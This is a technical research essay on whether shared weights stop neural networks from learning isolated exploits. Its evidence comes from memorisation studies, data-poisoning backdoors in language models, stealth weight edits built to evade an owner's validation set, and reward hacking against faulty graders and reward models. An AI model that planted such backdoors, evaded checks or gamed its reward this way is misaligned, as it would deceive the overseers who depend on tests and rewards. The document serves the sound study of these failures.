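If every training image is given a random label, two similar photographs of a cat may have to produce "ship" and "frog", so fitting the labels takes thousands of changes that each affect only a few inputs. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained standard image classifiers on such labels without adjusting the training settings. A network with 1.6 million weights fitted all 50,000 random labels of CIFAR-10, while its accuracy on new images was 9.8%, about the same as guessing. On ImageNet, a network fitted 95.2% of about a million random labels from 1,000 classes. Training took only a small constant factor longer than with the true labels.

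Zhang and colleagues also proved that a ReLU network with one hidden layer and only $2n+d$ weights can produce any $n$ outputs on any $n$ different inputs, where each input is a list of $d$ numbers. The construction orders the inputs along one direction and spaces the neurons' thresholds so that the first input activates one neuron, the second activates two, and so on. The neurons' output weights can then be set in that order, each fitting one more input without changing the outputs on earlier ones. So a large network can easily represent isolated exploits, and if they are rare, the reason must lie in training. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) concludes from the random-label results that deep learning generalises well even though the functions it can learn are not all simple.

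Coupling seems to slow the fitting. Networks began to fit images made of random pixels sooner than real photographs with random labels. Zhang and colleagues suggest that random-pixel images differ more from one another, which would make it easier to give each its own label. Weight decay, which penalizes large weights, should limit how well a network can confine changes to a few inputs. AlexNet did fail to fit random labels on CIFAR-10 with weight decay, but the other networks tested with it still fitted them perfectly.

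When every label is random, the network has no normal behaviour to preserve, so we can't tell from these runs whether the changes were isolated. In *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019) found that fitting random labels first can make a network much less accurate on new images, even after it learns the true labels. They first trained classifiers on several partly blanked copies of each image, each copy with its own random label, and then trained the same networks on the true labels. With plain SGD on CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 fitted every true label but classified only 56.0% of new images correctly, compared with 84.8% when training started from random weights. The second stage moved the weights only about a fifth as far as training from random weights did, and it corrected the outputs on the training images but left many others wrong.

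Data augmentation (training on cropped and mirrored copies), weight decay and momentum together brought accuracy to 95.3% from either starting point. Augmentation adds each image's close neighbours to the objective, which is the remedy one would expect from the coupling argument. However, momentum adds no neighbours, and it nearly closed the gap on its own (89.0% against 89.2%). *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) also found that training on random labels can help or hurt a later task, so this training must change features that the network uses for other images.

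When a network learns wrong labels, its outputs on those inputs nevertheless seem to depend on parts of the weights that matter for few other inputs. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, trained an image classifier on ImageNet with 10% of the labels randomised. They then ranked directions in the weights by how sharply the loss curves along them, averaged over many images. A memorised image makes the loss curve sharply along certain directions, but these differ from image to image, so the average curvature along each is low. The average stays high along directions that many images share.

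Removing the low-curvature directions from two layers cut the share of wrong labels that the classifier reproduced from 81.6% to 3.5%. It now gave the true label for 66.5% of the mislabelled images, so memorising the wrong labels had not erased its ordinary predictions for them. Accuracy on new images also rose from 67.0% to 71.7%, so the wrong labels had probably made some predictions on other images worse.

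### Photographs that a classifier remembers

Ordinary datasets contain odd images and labelling mistakes that a network can fit only by remembering them one at a time. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, measured this by comparing networks trained with and without an example. If $h$ is the trained network, the memorisation of example $i$ is

$$\text{mem}(i) = P[h(x_i)=y_i \mid i \text{ in the training set}] - P[h(x_i)=y_i \mid i \text{ left out}]$$

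The influence of $i$ on a test image is the same difference, computed for the test image instead. To estimate these quantities for all images at once, they trained 2,000 networks on ImageNet and 4,000 on CIFAR-100, each on a random 70% of the data.

About 32% of the ImageNet training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. The images with the highest scores were unusual, ambiguous or mislabelled. Feldman and Zhang then looked for memorised images that raised the accuracy on a test image of the same class by at least 15 percentage points. They found such an effect on 1,462 of the 50,000 test images, and in 1,298 of these cases it came from only one training image. Effects above 40 points nearly always involved near-duplicates or photographs from the same series. But more than 80% of the effects were smaller, and most of those were between different photographs of similar-looking things.

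The 15-point threshold excludes smaller effects, which could add up over thousands of images. On CIFAR-100, their net contribution looks small. Retraining without the influential images lowered test accuracy by 2.54 points, and the 888 test images with large effects accounted for 2.38 of those points. Small benefits and small harms on the remaining images could still have cancelled each other out.

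These networks stored the labels in the layers before the last one. Feldman and Zhang took the internal features of a network trained on all of CIFAR-100 and retrained only the last layer on random subsets. Only 38 training images then had a memorisation score above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained whole networks. The fixed features already placed the memorised images close to others of their class, so the last layer could classify them without memorising their labels. A calculation with a fixed tangent kernel would miss how training changed the features.

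### Text that language models repeat word for word

Language models memorise passages as well as labels. Researchers usually test for this by extraction, which means giving the model the start of a training passage and checking whether it continues with exactly the words that follow. The opening and the continuation are commonly 50 tokens each, according to *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026). *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) says models can reproduce rare strings, private information, code and book passages, among other things, and names repetition as one of the clearest predictors of memorisation.

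*Merlin* (2026) summarises earlier measurements showing that memorisation grows with the logarithm of the number of copies in the training data. An approximate copy contributes about 0.8 times as much as an exact one, which suggests that training on one version of a passage strongly affects the model's output on other versions. *Position* (2025), a paper on privacy, argues that text seen fewer than four times poses no significant memorisation risk, because exact extraction usually requires repetition.

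Language models do memorise some rarely repeated passages, and memorising them is the closest thing in ordinary training to an isolated change. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) compared "recollected" passages, which were memorised after appearing at most five times in the training data, with "recited" passages, which were memorised but appeared more often. It used Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights. Two control groups contained passages with similar numbers of copies that were not memorised. Each of the four groups had 32 passages.

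At many points in training, they simulated a weight update and split its effect on a passage's loss into parts. The change caused by one part $u$ of the update is

$$-\lVert \Phi\rVert\,\lVert u\rVert\cos(\Phi, u)$$

where $\Phi$ is the gradient of the passage's loss, averaged along the step. The cosine is the alignment. If it is positive, that part of the update helps the model predict the passage.

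The first comparison measured how closely a passage's gradient aligned with the update that the passage itself caused. Under plain gradient descent with small steps, this alignment would be close to 1, but AdamW rescales each weight's update. In the billion-weight model, the alignment was 0.3 to 0.4 for recited passages, about 0.25 for recollected ones and about 0.18 for the controls. Training on a memorised passage therefore moved the weights in a direction more useful for that passage than training on a control passage did for the control.

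The second comparison was with updates on the rest of the data. For recited passages, the alignment was negative through most of training, so training on other text kept weakening the memory and repetition was needed to restore it. For recollected passages, the alignment was close to zero on average. Eichin and colleagues conclude that these memories lie in directions perpendicular to most other updates and so persist without repetition.

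This is a serious problem for the idea that isolated changes must be hard to make. The alignment was also near zero for both control groups, which suggests an ordinary passage usually has little coupling with an average batch. However, the average can be zero even when a few neighbours are strongly coupled, and effects of opposite sign can cancel. The count of five copies may also be too low. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) cites evidence that models can complete some texts they never saw verbatim, so a passage with few exact copies may have been learned partly from similar passages. The simulated updates also left out momentum and used an estimate of AdamW's rescaling.

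Different memories seem to rely on some of the same parts of the network for recall, even when their gradients have little in common with the rest of the data. Setting a tiny fraction of the internal weights to zero stopped the billion-weight model from reproducing the sampled passages and raised the loss on the controls by less than 0.1. In models up to that size, Eichin and colleagues could do the same by intervening on a single attention head, a component that passes information between token positions.

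Merullo and colleagues found a similar mixture in OLMo-2, a language model with 7 billion weights. Removing low-curvature directions from three layers reduced exact recall from 99.9% to 3.4% on memorised training passages and to 16.1% on a separate set of historical quotations. Logical reasoning scores stayed at 95% to 106% of their original values, but scores fell to 66% to 74% of the original on arithmetic-heavy tasks and 74% to 86% on factual questions without a source text. Accuracy fell more on rare facts than on common ones. The directions that hold memorised text apparently also serve other narrow skills, so removing isolated changes in bulk weakens those skills too.

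### What memorisation implies for exploits

Memorisation is the strongest evidence here against the coupling argument, because models memorise particular passages without anyone intending it. But the training objective does reward memorisation, since every memorised passage was a target for the model to predict. *Apertus* (2025) reports on two language models trained with a loss that skips some of the tokens, so that the objective never rewards predicting a whole passage. Neither model showed verbatim memorisation of test passages, even after 128 exposures.

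A grader with a bug on one question rewards an unusual output on that input. Learning this output is similar to fitting a wrong label or memorizing a passage. Networks can fit wrong labels and recall passages they have seen five times, so coupling is not enough to prevent this kind of learning.

Reinforcement learning differs from supervised training in that the model must produce an output before it can be rewarded for it. Suppose a model gives each token of a 50-token passage a probability of 10%. Supervised training raises the passage's probability from the first encounter because the data contains the words, and learning the passage perfectly lowers the total loss by $50\ln 10$, or about 115. In reinforcement learning, the model would first have to write the passage by chance, which has a probability of $10^{-50}$ on each attempt. A short exploit is much easier to find. If the model gives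 a particular wrong answer to a question 1% of the time and a bug in the grader rewards it, a thousand attempts will include about ten rewarded examples, and the model could learn the answer much as it would learn a wrong label.

Memorisation therefore shows that coupling does not generally prevent isolated behaviour. It leaves open how often training would find an isolated exploit that nobody had written into the data. For long or improbable exploits, the difficulty of sampling them is a more convincing obstacle than side effects on other inputs.

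### A rare trigger in the training data

A backdoor is behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase. An attacker can create one by poisoning the training data, which means getting suitable documents into it. Models train on text from the public web, so the number of documents needed strongly affects how practical an attack is.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that that number hardly grows with the dataset, even though a larger dataset has more clean text to dilute the poison. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and tried to make them produce gibberish after a trigger. In the standard runs, the training data grew with the model from about 12 billion to 260 billion tokens. The backdoor worked at every model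 size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

The result also held in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained an 8-billion-weight Llama model to comply with harmful requests only when they contained a trigger phrase. Raising the amount of harmless data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the number of poisoned examples needed. The model still refused harmful requests without the trigger, and it usually refused those with a similar but different phrase. The training data included refusals of requests with no trigger but none of requests with a similar phrase, so the model had learned a narrower rule than the data required.

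A small model of the internal features shows why a distinctive trigger makes this possible. Suppose a prompt has an ordinary feature vector $c$, and the trigger adds a component of length $\tau$ in a direction that no ordinary prompt uses. If training changes only a final linear layer, the tangent kernel is the inner product of the feature vectors. The triggered prompt has a kernel of $\lVert c\rVert^2+\tau^2$ with itself and $\lVert c\rVert^2$ with the same prompt without the trigger. To change the output only when the trigger is present, the weights must move along the trigger's direction. Relative to a change that is free to affect other prompts, the isolation cost is

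$$1+\frac{\lVert c\rVert^2}{\tau^2}$$

When $c$ has length 1, this is 101 for a faint trigger ($\tau=0.1$), 2 for $\tau=1$, and 1.1 for $\tau=3$. Adding ordinary prompts does not raise it, because none of them has any component in the trigger's direction.

The same model could explain why the number of poisoned documents needed is constant. Only poisoned documents produce a gradient along the trigger's direction, so extra clean text does not counteract the backdoor there. Early updates on poisoned documents also disturb ordinary outputs through $c$. The coupling argument treats the need to cancel such side effects as a disadvantage of an isolated exploit, but here training on the clean documents cancels them anyway.

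When Souly and colleagues continued training a model on clean data alone, a backdoor that made it switch from English to German slowly weakened. This could happen if later updates overlapped slightly with the trigger's direction or if the features drifted. They also found that putting more poisoned documents in each batch made each document less effective, perhaps because the model needs a certain number of successive updates to learn the behaviour. They did not test whether backdoors from pretraining survive realistic safety training.

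A trigger that looks distinctive to a person may not have a distinctive gradient. Reddy and colleagues found failed tool calls and arithmetic problems written as stories among the fine-tuning examples whose gradients most resembled those of unsafe answers. Any effect a backdoor has on inputs without the trigger also depends on gradient similarity, which may not be apparent from reading the inputs.

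Unlike an isolated exploit, a backdoor works on every prompt that contains its trigger, which may be an enormous number, and the model learns it from examples that an attacker supplied. Still, backdoors show that ordinary gradient descent on a few hundred unusual documents can make a model behave very differently on two almost identical prompts. A model could also learn an exploit with little effect on other inputs if the exploit's inputs shared a rare feature and training rewarded it often enough.

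### Editing a single fact

Researchers can also edit a trained model's weights directly. Methods such as ROME and MEMIT alter selected weight matrices so that the model gives a new answer to a factual question. A good edit must also change answers that depend on the edited fact. For example, an edit that makes the model treat Leonardo DiCaprio as a Syrian citizen should change its answers about his language and currency, but not about his date of birth.

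Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, note that direct edits typically succeed more than 90% of the time, whereas related facts change correctly in at most about half of cases. To explain the difference, they compared the gradients of the two facts before the edit. If $q_x$ and $a_x$ are the question and original answer for the edited fact, and $q_y$ and $a_y$ those for a related one, their measure is

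$$\cos\left(\nabla_w P(a_x\mid q_x),\; \nabla_w P(a_y\mid q_y)\right)$$

This gradient similarity is a normalised version of the tangent kernel, applied to answer probabilities. In GPT-2 XL and a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model, an edit carried over to related facts more successfully when their gradients were more similar to the edited fact's, with correlations as high as 0.85.

Gradient similarity also helps explain some strange errors. After the DiCaprio edit, models completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The gradients of a fact and its negation were very similar, which agrees with later measurements by Chang, Mucsányi and Oh. Models also gave "Syria" as his language, and the edited fact's gradient was closer to the gradient for that wrong answer than to the gradient for the correct one, "Arabic". When Qin and colleagues edited a bilingual model in one language and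 questioned it in the other, both the gradient similarity and the success rate were low.

The evidence is weaker for the side effects that matter most to the coupling argument. On facts that should have stayed the same, Qin and colleagues found no significant correlation between gradient similarity and the change in probability. A one-step gradient update would change an answer according to its kernel with the edited fact, whether or not the answer should change. But ROME and MEMIT do not take an ordinary gradient step, and they change only a few matrices, so a gradient over all the weights may not predict their effects well. The correlation of 0.85 may also partly reflect the difference between successful and failed edits, which formed two clusters in the data. Qin and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational.

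There is a structural reason to expect some side effects from these methods. Suppose an edit adds the product of a column $u$ and a row $k^\top$ to a weight matrix. For an internal vector $h$, the layer's output then changes by

$$(k^\top h)\,u$$

This is zero only if $h$ is exactly perpendicular to $k$. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024) point out in *Stealth edits to large language models* that each ROME or MEMIT edit slightly alters the internal representation of every input. They doubt that anyone could guarantee the model's general performance after many such edits. Most of the alterations may be too small to change an answer, so a model can pass a test of unrelated facts even though its representations of them have changed.

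### Edits that change one response

A ReLU neuron can avoid even these small changes because it outputs exactly zero below its threshold. If it responds only to one input's features, it can change the network's output on that input and no others. Whether such a neuron can exist depends on how the inputs' features are arranged, but in high-dimensional spaces they are usually far enough apart.

Tyukin, Higham and colleagues (2021), in *The Feasibility and Inevitability of Stealth Attacks*, proved a version of this for a person who edits a network and an owner who checks it on a secret validation set. Their first theorem has three main conditions:

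- The validation set is finite, and the editor knows an upper limit $M$ on its size.
- The internal features of all validation inputs lie within a ball whose radius the editor knows.
- For any point on a certain sphere inside that ball, some possible input has features close to it.

The editor picks the triggering input through a random point on that sphere. If its features match the point exactly, the probability that the edit alters the output on any validation input is at most

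$$M\;\frac{\Gamma(n/2)}{2\sqrt{\pi}\;\Gamma\!\left(\frac{n+1}{2}\right)}\;\frac{(1-s^2)^{(n-1)/2}}{s}$$

Here $n$ is the number of feature dimensions and $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial. The number $s$ lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when the edit responds to a smaller region. With 2,500 validation inputs and $s=0.3$, the bound is above 1 for $n=100$, so it gives no guarantee. It is about 0.02 for $n=200$ and about one in a million for $n=400$. Bringing $s$ close to 1 can also make the bound small in few dimensions, but this requires a more precise match and larger weights.

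The third condition is demanding. At $n=200$, if the features miss the chosen point by 5% of its distance from the centre, the guaranteed chance of success falls from 98% to 10.5%. Tyukin and colleagues prove a stronger guarantee, 99.0% in the same example, when the validation inputs are random and their features are not too concentrated in any small region. Every version of the guarantee covers only the validation set, so an owner who tested close variants of the trigger might see the outputs on those change too.

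Sutton and colleagues extended the theory to language models and replaced the raw number of dimensions with a measure of how well separated the features are. Let $q$ be the probability that two randomly drawn prompts have features closer together than a certain limit, which the edit's sensitivity determines. They define the intrinsic dimension as $n=-1-\log_2 q$ and prove that a random prompt activates the edit with probability at most

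$$2^{-(1+n)/2}=\sqrt{q}$$

The square root comes from considering two prompts at once. If a random prompt activates the edit with probability $p$, two independent prompts both activate it with probability $p^2$. Two prompts that both activate the edit must have features close to the trigger's, and therefore close to each other, so $p^2$ cannot exceed $q$. If one pair of prompts in a million is that close, at most one random prompt in a thousand activates the edit.

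The theorem applies when the model scales its features to a fixed length before the edited layer, as most current language models do, and the test prompts are drawn independently from some distribution. It limits only the average over that distribution, so an edit could respond to every paraphrase of its trigger and still satisfy the bound if such paraphrases are rare. A companion theorem fixes the test prompt and draws the trigger at random, for example by adding typing errors to a sentence. It gives the same kind of bound, but based on how close two random triggers are rather than two random prompts.

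In experiments with Llama 3, GPT-J and Mamba, Sutton and colleagues made 1,000 separate edits for each of two sets of factual prompts. In the middle and later layers, almost no other prompt in the set activated an edit. Edits in early layers, where the features had a lower intrinsic dimension, were less selective. When the trigger was a sentence with particular typing errors, the same sentence with other errors rarely activated the edit, so the trigger was nearly limited to a single input. The edits did slightly change the models' other text, in later layers mostly because the edit had replaced an existing neuron. The theorem does not cover this effect.

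These results show that isolated behaviour is possible in a network with shared weights, and that a small change can produce it. But the editors chose the input and the response in advance and constructed the change directly instead of finding it by gradient descent. A ReLU neuron with random initial weights responds to roughly half of all inputs, so a training step that uses it affects many of them. If a neuron responded to only one input, training could use it to change the output on that input without affecting any others, but the theorems do not cover how often training produces such neurons by itself.

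## Comparing input attacks with weight training directly

According to the coupling argument, the gap between input attacks and ordinary training comes from shared weights. But the two searches differ in other ways that might also explain the gap.

### Rival explanations

| Difference | Input attack | Weight training | What a test of coupling must hold fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | A failure | A high average score | The score that both searches maximise |
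| Examples judged at once | Usually one | The whole training set, averaged | The number of inputs that count towards the score |
| Freedom to leave ordinary data | The attacker can build inputs unlike any real one | The prompts come from the data, and only reinforcement learning lets the responses vary | The inputs and responses that each search may use |
| Feedback | Often the gradient of the score | In reinforcement learning, scores of sampled responses | The type of feedback |
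| KL penalty | Usually none | Often present | The penalty and its strength |
| Stopping | When the attack succeeds | Often when quality starts to fall | The number of attempts per input and the stopping rule |

An experiment could meet the conditions in the last column by training a language model twice against the same flawed grader. In one run, all prompts would share a single LoRA adapter. In the other, each prompt would have its own, so an update for one prompt could not affect another. If coupling suppresses isolated exploits, the separate adapters should learn more of them. Existing experiments are less controlled, but several change one or two of these factors while keeping the weights shared.

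### Training on a single problem

Training on one example means the objective no longer averages over many, so an exploit's gain doesn't have to exceed the harm it does on other examples. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B this way in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*. They filled each batch with 128 copies of one mathematics problem, sampled eight responses to each copy and rewarded those whose final answer matched the label.

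Training on a single geometry problem raised accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same result as training on 1,209 problems. It also raised the average over six mathematics benchmarks from 17.6% to 35.7%. Accuracy on a set of school science questions rose from 48.0% to 55.8%, whereas training on the 1,209 problems lowered it to 42.2%. Most of the other problems tested gave gains of roughly 30 points on MATH500, and the gains were not concentrated in the topic of the training problem.

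The controls used a problem about wind pressure on a sail. Its label was 12.8, although 12.7 is more accurate.

| Condition | MATH500 accuracy |
|---|---|
| No training | 36.0% |
| Full training objective | 74.8% |
| Reward for a correct answer only, with no other terms | 71.8% |
| Reward for any answer in the right format | 65.4% |
| Bonus for varied output only | 63.4% |
| Wrong label: 4 | 57.0% |
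| Wrong label: an arbitrary large number | 64.4% |
| No training, but the solved problem in the prompt | 59.0% |

Much of the gain did not depend on learning the right answer to the sail problem. The untrained model often failed to present its answer in the required format, and up to about 40% of its responses on MATH500 ended in repetition. Rewarding the format alone fixed part of this, and rewarding the correct answer added another 7.4 points in a like-for-like comparison. Putting the solved problem in the prompt of a larger, 7-billion-weight model raised its accuracy from 51.0% to 75.4%, close to the 79.2% it reached through training. The update on one problem therefore seems to have brought out abilities the models already had.

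Qwen's training data may also have included the test problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the models' improvement under uninformative rewards mainly to memorised MATH-500 problems, and finds that only correct rewards helped consistently on a clean benchmark. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports that training with incorrect rewards improved Qwen3-8B but not a Llama or an OLMo model. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) instead proposes that training on random rewards mostly changes how varied a model's output is. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that the gains, including those from one-example training, are weaker in OLMo and Llama models. In the one-example experiment, a 3-billion-weight Llama model improved on MATH-500 only from 40.8% to 45.8%. Training on one example probably does improve performance on other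 problems, but the size of the improvement in Qwen is weak evidence about coupling in general.

Late in training on the sail problem, the model also showed something close to isolated behaviour. After about 1,400 steps, or 1.4 million sampled responses, its reasoning on that problem turned into multilingual gibberish mixed with pieces of the correct calculation. Its responses to test problems stayed readable, and its MATH500 accuracy was 74%. Nothing in the objective protected those test problems, since even the KL penalty applied only to responses to the sail problem. Under the coupling argument, one would expect the gibberish to spread, so this result is some evidence against it. The gibberish may have been a mild exploit of a small bonus for varied output in the objective. However, Wang and colleagues did not report how the model answered the same problem with different numbers, which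 would show how isolated the behaviour was.

### What the policy has to produce first

The untrained model sometimes answers 4, and training on that wrong label taught it to do so regularly. The model never produced the large number, the other wrong label in the table, so it never received a reward for it and didn't learn it. Both runs used the same network, problem and training method. Supervised training could have taught either answer.

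Rewarding the answer 4 is much like using a grader with a bug on one question. The model learned to exploit the bug, and its MATH500 accuracy was 7.4 points lower than with the label it could not learn. Learning the exploit apparently hurt performance on other problems, as coupling predicts, but this did not prevent the model from learning it because those problems were not in the objective. The accuracies come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they may understate the damage.

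Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, explain why reinforcement learning neglects unlikely responses even if sampling is not a problem. They analyse a model with a single prompt in which each response $y$ has a fixed feature vector $\phi(y)$, and its logit is the inner product of that vector with the weights. When training follows the exact gradient of the average reward, the logit changes at the rate

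$$\pi(y)\,A(y)\,\lVert\phi(y)\rVert^2 + \sum_{z\neq y}\pi(z)\,A(z)\,\langle\phi(z),\phi(y)\rangle$$

Here $\pi(y)$ is the response's current probability and $A(y)$ is its advantage, the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. The inner product of two feature vectors is the tangent kernel between the two logits, so the sum describes coupling between responses. The first term is the response's effect on itself, which is tiny if the response is improbable, even if its reward is large.

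Suppose an exploit earns a reward of 1, the only alternative response earns 0, and their feature vectors are perpendicular and of length 1. Policy-gradient training takes about 54 units of time to raise the exploit's probability from 1% to 50%, and about 500,000 units if the probability starts at one in a million. Supervised training on the exploit would take 2.8 and 7.4 units, respectively. GRPO divides each advantage by the spread of the rewards, which in this idealised case shortens the 500,000 units to about 1,000. The policy's probabilities don't slow an attacker who follows the gradient of the grader's score with respect to the text.

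Shang and colleagues also prove a general bound. Let a flawed reward and the true reward differ by at most $\Delta$, and only on a set of responses $Z$. If no feature vector is longer than $B$ and the initial probability of $Z$ satisfies

$$\pi_0(Z) \le \frac{2\varepsilon}{\Delta\,e^{10B^2T}}$$

then training on either reward until time $T$ gives policies whose probabilities for any set of responses differ by at most $\varepsilon$. With $B=1$, $\Delta=2$ and a tolerance of 1%, the exploit must start below about one in two million for $T=1$, and below one in 50 billion for $T=2$. The guarantee therefore expires if training continues long enough. It also assumes fixed features, exact gradients and one prompt. With only one prompt there can be no coupling between prompts, yet training still ignores rare exploits for a long time. This makes it a real alternative to the coupling argument.

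### Exploits that many inputs share

When there are many prompts, sampling and coupling both help a policy learn a trick that is rewarded on all of them. Suppose a policy uses the trick in one response out of 10,000, and each training pass draws eight responses to each of 10,000 prompts. If the trick is rewarded on only one prompt, the policy will earn that reward about once in 1,250 passes, compared with about eight times per pass if it is rewarded on every prompt. Because the prompts share weights, what the policy learns from each rewarded example can also affect its responses to the other prompts.

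Experiments with faulty graders show the same tendency. Gupta and Joshi (2026) review 58 studies in *Checking the Checkers* and conclude that the kind of error a grader makes matters more than how often it makes it. Their clearest case is an experiment by Egashira and colleagues, who planted errors in a grader for arithmetic problems. When the grader accepted any response containing "python", true accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a clean grader. When it accepted responses that opened with "Certainly", accuracy was 64.3%. The policy did not learn to exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. The damage followed the trigger's initial frequency multiplied by its advantage, a product that also appears in the first term of Shang and colleagues' formula.

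Similar failures occur with graders that nobody has sabotaged. In one study, a language model used as a judge tended to accept responses that opened as if reasoning would follow, and 94.26% of the policy's outputs became just "Thought Process:". In another study, five of the ten runs on competition mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty responses.

Errors that differ from question to question usually do less harm. In another study in the review, the grader rewarded wrong answers and rejected right ones on 40% of the questions. A Qwen model still reached 72.02% on MATH500, against 75.85% with correct rewards. The wrong answers to different questions have little in common, whereas sound reasoning is rewarded on the remaining 60%, so coupling should favour the reasoning. But memorised test problems may have inflated both figures, and a Llama model collapsed when only 30% of the rewards were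 reversed. The model's accuracy on the training questions with reversed rewards would be more informative, because it could have learned isolated exploits there.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studies a case closer to naturally occurring isolated exploits, in which automatic tests accept some wrong programs on particular tasks. Gupta and Joshi report that these errors raised the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on other tasks by only 0.20. A model that had learned a separate exploit for each faulty task would produce this pattern, but the higher reward does not prove that this happened, because lenient tests also raise the score of a model that has learned nothing from them.

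A better test would change only how widely an exploit works. In one run, a single trigger word would earn the reward on every question. In the other, each question would have its own trigger word, which the policy already used as often as the common one. If the policy learned the common word and ignored the separate ones, the reason could still be that the common word had more rewarded examples. Giving each question more samples in the second run would rule that out.

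### Training a policy to find failures

Adv-RM, the method introduced in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, changes the goal of training and keeps the weights shared. It trains a policy to find responses that one reward model overrates. Since humans cannot check every response, the method uses disagreement with a second reward model as a sign of poor quality. With $R_1$ as the target and $R_2$ as the second model, the policy's reward is

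$$R_1(x,y) - \lambda R_2(x,y)$$

as long as $R_1$ scores the response above the starting model's average for that prompt. The constant $\lambda$ was between 8 and 12, so the policy gained most from responses that $R_2$ considered terrible. If the target's score falls below the threshold, the policy receives a lower reward that depends only on $R_1$.

The first experiment used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement and trained two smaller ones on its preferences. An attack counted as a strict success if the smaller model under attack scored the response above average while the large model scored it more than 1.96 standard deviations below average. The adversarial policy succeeded on 93% of its training prompts and all the held-out ones. A policy trained in the ordinary way, for three times as long as the run that gave the best results, succeeded on 2.9% of training prompts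 and 1.3% of held-out ones. Most of its responses were still good, with quirks such as excessive formatting.

Both policies used shared weights, so weight sharing cannot explain why the ordinary policy found so few failures. Their different goals probably account for most of the gap. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, however, because standard training includes a KL penalty that the adversarial reward lacks, and the evaluation used the best of four adversarial responses per prompt.

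The experiment also included input attacks. One replaced words in an existing response with synonyms, tried dozens of variants and kept those that most raised the target's score. Another rewrote the response in a different style. Neither produced a strict success. In this case, training weights found extreme failures much more readily than changing one input at a time, which is the reverse of what the coupling argument is meant to explain. But these attacks made only modest changes to a response and did not use the grader's gradient, so stronger ones might have done better.

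Human annotators judged as successful 79% to 100% of the adversarial policy's attacks on three leading reward models, compared with 18% to 24% for ordinary training that ran too long. One reward model gave high scores to responses that merely repeated the prompt, another to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the third to responses without punctuation. These tricks work on a wide range of prompts, which is probably why the policy succeeded so often on prompts it had not seen. The tricks rarely worked on other reward models.

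Repairing the reward models took relatively few examples. About 1,000 pairs that ranked an adversarial response below an ordinary one went into the training data, and after two rounds of this the attack no longer worked. Ordinary reinforcement learning could then run about three times as long before the policy began to exploit the grader. Adding more pairs made the final policy worse, perhaps because the adversarial responses were so alike. The earlier dispute was about whether each exploit needs its own correction. A correction to a shared exploit evidently spreads well, but the experiment provides little evidence about isolated exploits, because this attack was unlikely to find them.

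### Penalties, stopping and the gradient norm

In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) compared ways of restraining a policy while keeping the model and grader the same. They trained small Qwen models on school mathematics problems from GSM8K. A judge model with 1.5 billion weights was given the correct answer and scored each response from 1 to 5.

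Without restraint, the smaller policy's score from the judge rose sharply, while its true accuracy peaked early and then collapsed. The policy had begun to fill its responses with brackets and invented formatting tags, and the norm (length) of its gradient rose as this began. The table gives true accuracy on test problems.

| | 0.5 billion weights | 1.5 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% |
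| No restraint | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient penalty | 41.0% | 67.8% |

When Ackermann and colleagues replaced the judge with a simple rule that checked the answer, the larger policy reached 72.9% without any restraint. The weights were shared in both cases, so the difference between 72.9% and 1.9% comes from the grader. Coupling did not stop the policy from adopting an exploit on nearly every question.

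The gradient penalty changes the objective from the average proxy reward $\hat{J}(w)$ to

$$\hat{J}(w) - \gamma\,\lVert\nabla_w \hat{J}(w)\rVert^2$$

where $\gamma$ sets its strength. It steers training towards flat regions, where small changes to the weights hardly affect the reward. The reasoning is that an exploit often sits on a sharp peak, where a slight change to a response causes a large change in its score. If the true reward varies smoothly, such a jump must be an error by the grader. The supporting proof assumes continuous outputs with normally distributed noise, which text does not satisfy, so the experiments carry most of the weight. Ackermann and colleagues also warn that a grader might have broad, flat regions where it is wrong. The penalty could then steer the policy into them.

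The rising norm is consistent with an exploit shared across many questions. The gradient of $\hat{J}$ is an average over questions, so it becomes long when the gradients for many questions point in the same direction. An exploit on only one of 10,000 questions, even with a gradient of length 100, would add at most 0.01 to the length of the average, so a gradient penalty or an alarm based on the norm would probably miss it. However, the norm could also have risen because the gradients for individual questions became longer, and the experiments did not separate these two explanations.

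The results confirm that a KL penalty affects whether training ends in an exploit, at least for the larger model. Its effect on how far an exploit spreads depends on which inputs the penalty covers. In reinforcement learning, the penalty usually covers the training prompts and limits how extreme the behaviour becomes on them. By contrast, the penalty that confined bad advice to medicine covered questions outside medicine.

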